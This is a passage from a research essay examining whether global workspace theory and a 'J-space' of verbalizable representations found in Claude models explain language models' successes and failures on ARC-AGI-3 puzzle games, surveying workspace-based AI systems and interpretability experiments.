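### Is retained memory a workspace?

The Provider Adapter is arguably part of a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache list holding information over time among the tasks that seem to require consciousness, and the 1998 simulation needed its workspace to give any delayed answer. A model that loses its reasoning after every move can act on a discovery immediately but can't build on it later.

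Compaction also involves selection. Parts of a long history compete for space in a short summary, and whatever is included is available to every later step, whether the model is exploring, predicting or planning. On this reading, the Standard harness interrupts a workspace that the Provider Adapter lets continue, so the low scores were a kind of broadcast failure caused by the harness.

The obvious reply is that a stored record isn't broadcast. People have many memories they aren't thinking about, and workspace theory doesn't count those as conscious. Someone's old address, for example, enters the workspace only when it becomes active and available to many processes at once. A summary in a file is more like an address written in a book than one that a person is thinking about.

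Astra's weights and internal connections were also the same with both harnesses, so any mechanism that broadcasts information through the model during a single step was the same too. The lack of such a mechanism therefore can't explain Astra's low scores with the Standard harness. Either Astra had one all along, or it also lacked one when it got near-perfect scores with a better summary, which would show that the games can be solved without it.

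The Standard harness also makes Astra's notes available to every later step. The Provider Adapter mainly adds more and better content. A defender of the workspace reading can reply that the relevant system is the model and its harness together. That is reasonable, but the missing-broadcast explanation then predicts much the same results as the search-and-memory explanation, so these experiments can't distinguish between them.

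A better experiment would hold memory constant and change only which parts of the system can use it. Lencevicius and ARC Prize varied what the harness kept, but the whole model could read whatever it kept. Instead, four copies of one model could play a game together, with one exploring, one writing down rules, one planning and one checking predictions. Each copy would keep its own full record.

In the first condition, messages travel only along fixed routes that worked well on a set of practice games. For instance, new rules go to the planner, and failed predictions go to the copy that writes the rules. In the second condition, the system selects one message at a time and sends it to all four copies. Both conditions use the same number of model calls, and each copy reads the same amount of text, with its own older notes filling any unused space.

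If lost memory was the whole problem, both teams should do well on every game. If broadcast matters, they should do equally well on games like the practice ones, but the team with fixed routes should fall behind when a new game requires an unplanned exchange, such as sending news of a failed prediction to the explorer. Researchers would also need to try several sets of fixed routes, because one badly chosen set could make broadcast look better than it is.

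## AI systems with a workspace, and signs of broadcast in language models

Since the 1990s, researchers have built workspaces into some programs. These programs allow a more direct test of the missing-broadcast explanation than changing the harness does, because their designers decide which parts receive which information. If the explanation is right, a program with a workspace should handle new problems better than a similar program without one.

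### Programs built around a workspace

Franklin's *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* describes IDA, one of the earliest AI systems with a workspace, which found new posts for US Navy sailors at the end of each tour of duty. The Navy employed about 300 trained people to do this full-time. IDA exchanged emails with sailors in ordinary English and negotiated a job that suited both them and the Navy. Inside IDA, many small programs each checked for one kind of information and competed to bring it to the workspace. The workspace broadcast the winning information to all the other programs, and any that could use it responded.

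According to Franklin, IDA performed as well as the Navy's staff. But that compares IDA with people, not with a version of IDA that lacked broadcast. The work was also not new to IDA, though it was complicated, because the designers had built IDA to do it.

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal et al., 2021) applies the workspace idea to neural networks. Specialised modules compete to write to a few memory slots, which every module then reads. Goyal and colleagues reported better results than with networks in which each pair of modules exchanges information directly. The comparison is useful because information can travel between modules in both networks and only the route differs. The tasks, such as judging how shapes in a picture relate to one another, were much simpler than an ARC-AGI-3 game.

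In the same year, Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed a "global latent workspace" that would connect separately trained networks, such as one for pictures and one for text. Each network has its own internal code, and the workspace learns to translate between them. Translating a picture's code into the text code and back should return the original, so the system can learn partly by checking whether it does.

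Maytié and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with a workspace of this kind to act on a list of facts about its surroundings, then gave it pictures instead. With the full workspace, the agent could use what it had learned without further training. Versions with parts of the workspace missing didn't transfer as well. This is good evidence that a shared code helps when familiar information arrives in an unfamiliar form, though the agent didn't have to work out a new rule or goal.

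A 2025 experiment by Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen is closer to the chaining experiments on people. Their system adds two numbers by passing a digit through the workspace to a module that adds one, as many times as needed. It did better than standard networks with more weights on additions that hadn't appeared in training. However, the designers had already divided the task into suitable steps for their system, while the standard networks had to learn the steps. That advantage may have helped more than the workspace did.

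AlexNot is the only one of these systems that attempts ARC puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes it as inspired by global workspace theory. AlexNot has no neural network. It searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, keeping and varying the better candidates. Pattern-matchers for ideas such as objects and symmetry guide the search.

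AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. That is close to the 12.6% that ARC Prize lists for third place in the 2025 contest, although the contest used private puzzles. Combined with NVARC, the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53%. The experiments with altered versions of AlexNot are about compression, search and pattern-matching, not broadcast. Its score therefore shows that a cheap search with sensible built-in ideas can solve some new puzzles, but provides little evidence about the workspace.

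### When a broadcast goes unused

A program can also have a workspace and not use it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained small language models with built-in workspaces and checked what the models did with them. In their main design, one module can read who is holding each object and another can read where each person is, so neither can answer "Where is the football?" alone. The modules write messages, the messages compete, and a weighted mixture of them goes to every module.

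The four main models answered 98% of such questions correctly on test sets they hadn't trained on. With the workspace switched off, they answered only 21–27% correctly, but they still answered nearly all the questions that needed only one module.

This drop exaggerates how much the workspace contributes. The best possible guesses from one module's information would be right about half the time, but the models did worse than that because training had made them rely on the workspace. A fairer comparison would train a second system without a workspace from the start.

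He and Wu also swapped messages between stories. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. They replaced the message about the football with one from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A model would answer "room" if it ignored the new message and "kitchen" if it passed on the other story's answer. It would answer "hospital" only if it combined the message that Bill has the football with its own record of where Bill is. The main models gave the combined answer in 97% of cases.

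Broadcast mattered much less when one module could read all the facts. Two models with such a module answered every test question, and blocking the broadcast still left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. The module looked up the holder and then the holder's location. So a problem that needs two pieces of information doesn't need broadcast if one process can reach both.

The models also combined information when their modules sent messages from point to point, and when every message had the same weight and so didn't compete. Modules that hold different information must communicate to combine it, but on this evidence they don't need a global workspace to do so.

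### Looking for broadcast inside Claude

The transformers behind most language models have no built-in workspace. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads the list and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones wrote. Components called attention heads also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. But a workspace should hold a small selection of information for general use, and the residual stream carries everything.

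Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a selection in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with what a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream h would affect the final layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is the token where the change occurs and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages, so it captures what a change generally leads the model to output. The researchers used J(ℓ) to obtain a direction in the residual stream for each token in the model's vocabulary. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these directions can combine to form.

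In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the unstated intermediate word produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This resembles He and Wu's "hospital" result, because the swap supplies only the animal and the model supplies the number of legs.

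Broadcast should make the same information useful for many purposes. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's J-space during questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as number words tended to be. Some failures may come from the measuring method, which can only find concepts that match single tokens.

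Routine processing hardly depended on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and had to name an author who wrote in the same language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. Baars and Dehaene would expect this division between flexible and practised tasks.

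### Does the J-space matter more for new tasks?

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the heaviest version of this intervention, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions, grammar judgement and sentiment recognition barely changed.

The full set of 14 tests does not show a clear link with novelty. Performance also fell sharply on translation, summarising and trivia questions, all of which are common in language models' training. It hardly fell on finding the odd one out in a list. The J-space seems to matter when a model has to work out something unstated and then use it, whether or not the task is new.

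None of the 14 tests used ARC puzzles. A better test of novelty would remove the J-space while a model solved two sets of puzzles, one with rules it had practised and one with new rules that took the same number of steps to apply. If the J-space matters specifically for novelty, scores should fall more on the new rules than on the practised ones.

Removing the J-space reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, when reasoning in writing, the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

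### Checking the requirements

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three outside assessments of this work, invited by Anthropic. In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long list what global workspace theory traditionally requires: specialised modules, limited capacity, broadcast to all the modules, and selection influenced by what the workspace already contains. Dehaene's version also requires self-sustaining activity.

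A language model might meet these requirements in its residual stream, in the reasoning it writes down or in the harness around it.

| Requirement | Residual stream | Written reasoning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules | Partly. Different circuits do different jobs, but they may not form separate modules. | No. The same network writes and reads every step. | Yes, if the agent has separate programs for jobs such as vision and planning. |
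| Limited capacity | Yes for the J-space, which is a small part of the stream. | Only one token enters at a time, but a lot of earlier text stays readable. | Yes for a short summary, no for a complete log. |
| Competition | Probably. Ambiguous input settles on one reading. | Yes. Possible next tokens compete and one wins. | Sometimes. Observations may compete for room in a summary. |
| Broadcast to all modules | Only to later layers. | To every layer, once the model reads the token back in. | Only to the programs that the designer has connected. |
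| Sustained activity | There are no loops, though later tokens can draw on earlier ones. | The text remains, and the model can keep adding to it. | Files remain but do nothing until something reads them. |

The broadcast row shows why written reasoning matters. Information in a transformer only moves towards later layers, so layer 10 can't use a result computed in layer 40. Once the model writes the result down, however, the words go back in at the first layer and every layer can use them. A plain language model that answers at once makes little use of this loop.

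The J-space's capacity is harder to compare with people's. About 25 J-space directions are active at any moment, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but many of them express the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene holds that people can consciously process only one object at a time, so the J-space's limit may be looser.

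Gurnee and colleagues tested for ignition by feeding the model a blend of two country names. In the early layers, activity varied with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test like this in their commentary, and they accept that the result points towards all-or-none entry into the workspace. But any network that has to distinguish between two words might sharpen the difference from layer to layer, even without a workspace.

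Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measured ignition differently. He trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other information from each layer, and calculated how abruptly their accuracy rose. The average steepness was 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads. By his own formula, the width of the rise in layers is

w = 4.39 / steepness

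which gives about 0.03 layers for transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. The classifiers provide only one measurement per layer, so they can't reliably distinguish two widths that are both far below a single layer. Rahbar also expected stronger inputs to produce sharper transitions, as they should if this is ignition, and his results didn't confirm it. He considered testing whether the index predicts success with new combinations of words, but left that for future work.

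The clearest difference from the brain is in sustained activity. Dehaene and Naccache note that a transformer only reacts to input and has no loops that keep activity going by themselves. They suggest that its successive layers and the reuse of its output as input may partly make up for this. In a preliminary test with sequences whose first word determined the last, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

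### Disagreements about whether this is a workspace

Dehaene's view of machines has changed quickly. In 2017, he, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that machines still mostly did what the brain does unconsciously. They distinguished global availability (C1) from self-monitoring (C2). In his February 2026 lecture, Dehaene was still saying that machines lacked both. He gave the example of a low-fuel light. A driver who notices it can plan a stop, but in the car the same information does little more than switch on the light.

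By the summer, Dehaene and Naccache had concluded that the J-space meets the C1 requirement. One reason was a version of the test in which people try not to complete a word with one they have just seen. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name a different country. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space made Claude wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked. Claude seems to use the J-space to hold back an obvious answer, much as people need to have seen a word clearly to avoid it.

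They found only preliminary signs of C2, such as the word "damn" appearing in the J-space after the model had failed to suppress a thought. In his lecture, Dehaene describes self-monitoring as including a link between detecting errors and searching for another way to get an answer. Opus 4.7 lacked something like this link when it kept clicking on targets in the ARC game ka59 long after its theory had stopped working. So even on Dehaene's account, a model could have broadcast and still fail because it doesn't detect its own errors.

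Butlin and Long were more doubtful about earlier systems. In their 2023 report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, they and their colleagues compared AI systems with lists of indicators from several theories and judged that no current system was a strong candidate for consciousness. They developed the method further in a paper published online in 2025. In the commentary on Claude, Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence that some representations are available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single system, because the J-space method selects directions for being influential, and they could be influential for unrelated reasons. They also note that nobody has shown that there are separate modules for a workspace to connect.

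In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which combine a language model with separate parts for memory, perception and planning, come close to meeting the conditions of global workspace theory and could easily be made to meet them. If the theory is right, they say, such agents might then be phenomenally conscious. Their argument shows that the theory's conditions are easy to meet if ordinary software modules count. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) also identified parts of the workspace idea in existing AI methods, but described those systems as still far from general intelligence.

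Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, thinks "working memory" describes the J-space better than "global workspace" does. He argues that a workspace needs parallel units that compete to submit information and then receive the winner's message back, which a standard transformer can't provide. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, also calls the J-space a working memory in his commentary, but has no strong view on whether it is a workspace. He gives a practical reason for a model to have one. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model must store the 7 somewhere, and if many circuits can use a concept, storing it in the same form each time is efficient. Nanda reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

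The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. That criticism may be fair where consciousness is concerned, since swapping words can't reveal whether the model experiences anything. It has less force against the claims about what the J-space does, because the answer about legs could have stayed at 8 after the swap, which would have counted against them.

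For handling novel problems, what a mechanism does matters more than what it is called. A shared format that lets one part of a model use another part's results does much of what Baars and Dehaene say broadcast does for a new task, even if the parts aren't clearly separate modules and information flows only one way.

### What each answer implies

If the J-space is a workspace, then the lack of a workspace can't explain why models with a J-space fail. Gurnee and colleagues ran some of their experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. They didn't study Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18% according to ARC Prize, but that model probably has a J-space too.

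A defender of the missing-broadcast explanation could say that these models had a poor workspace, since many of the swaps failed, or that the workspace works well over a sentence but not over hundreds of moves in a game. Both replies are reasonable, but accepting either means giving up the claim that the workspace was missing. The second reply is also very close to the search-and-memory explanation.

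If Tait is right that transformers have no workspace, and GPT-6 Astra is a transformer, it solved its games without one. The strongest version of the claim would then be false for machines. It could still be true of people, whose brains might have no other way to connect their specialised areas.

The missing-broadcast explanation would be strongest if older models lacked a workspace and newer ones had developed one. Reasoning models offer some support for this, because writing out their steps gives them a loop that plain language models barely use. But those steps also give them more memory and more chances to search, and Opus 4.7 wrote out its reasoning while failing at the games.

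Researchers could test this with open models, since Nanda has shown that the method works on at least one. They could measure the J-space in a series of models from before and after the rise in ARC scores, using puzzles whose separate operations every model can perform. If a stronger J-space correlated with success at combining those operations, and removing it made the newer models fail as the older ones had, that would be the best evidence so far that a lack of broadcast had limited the older models.
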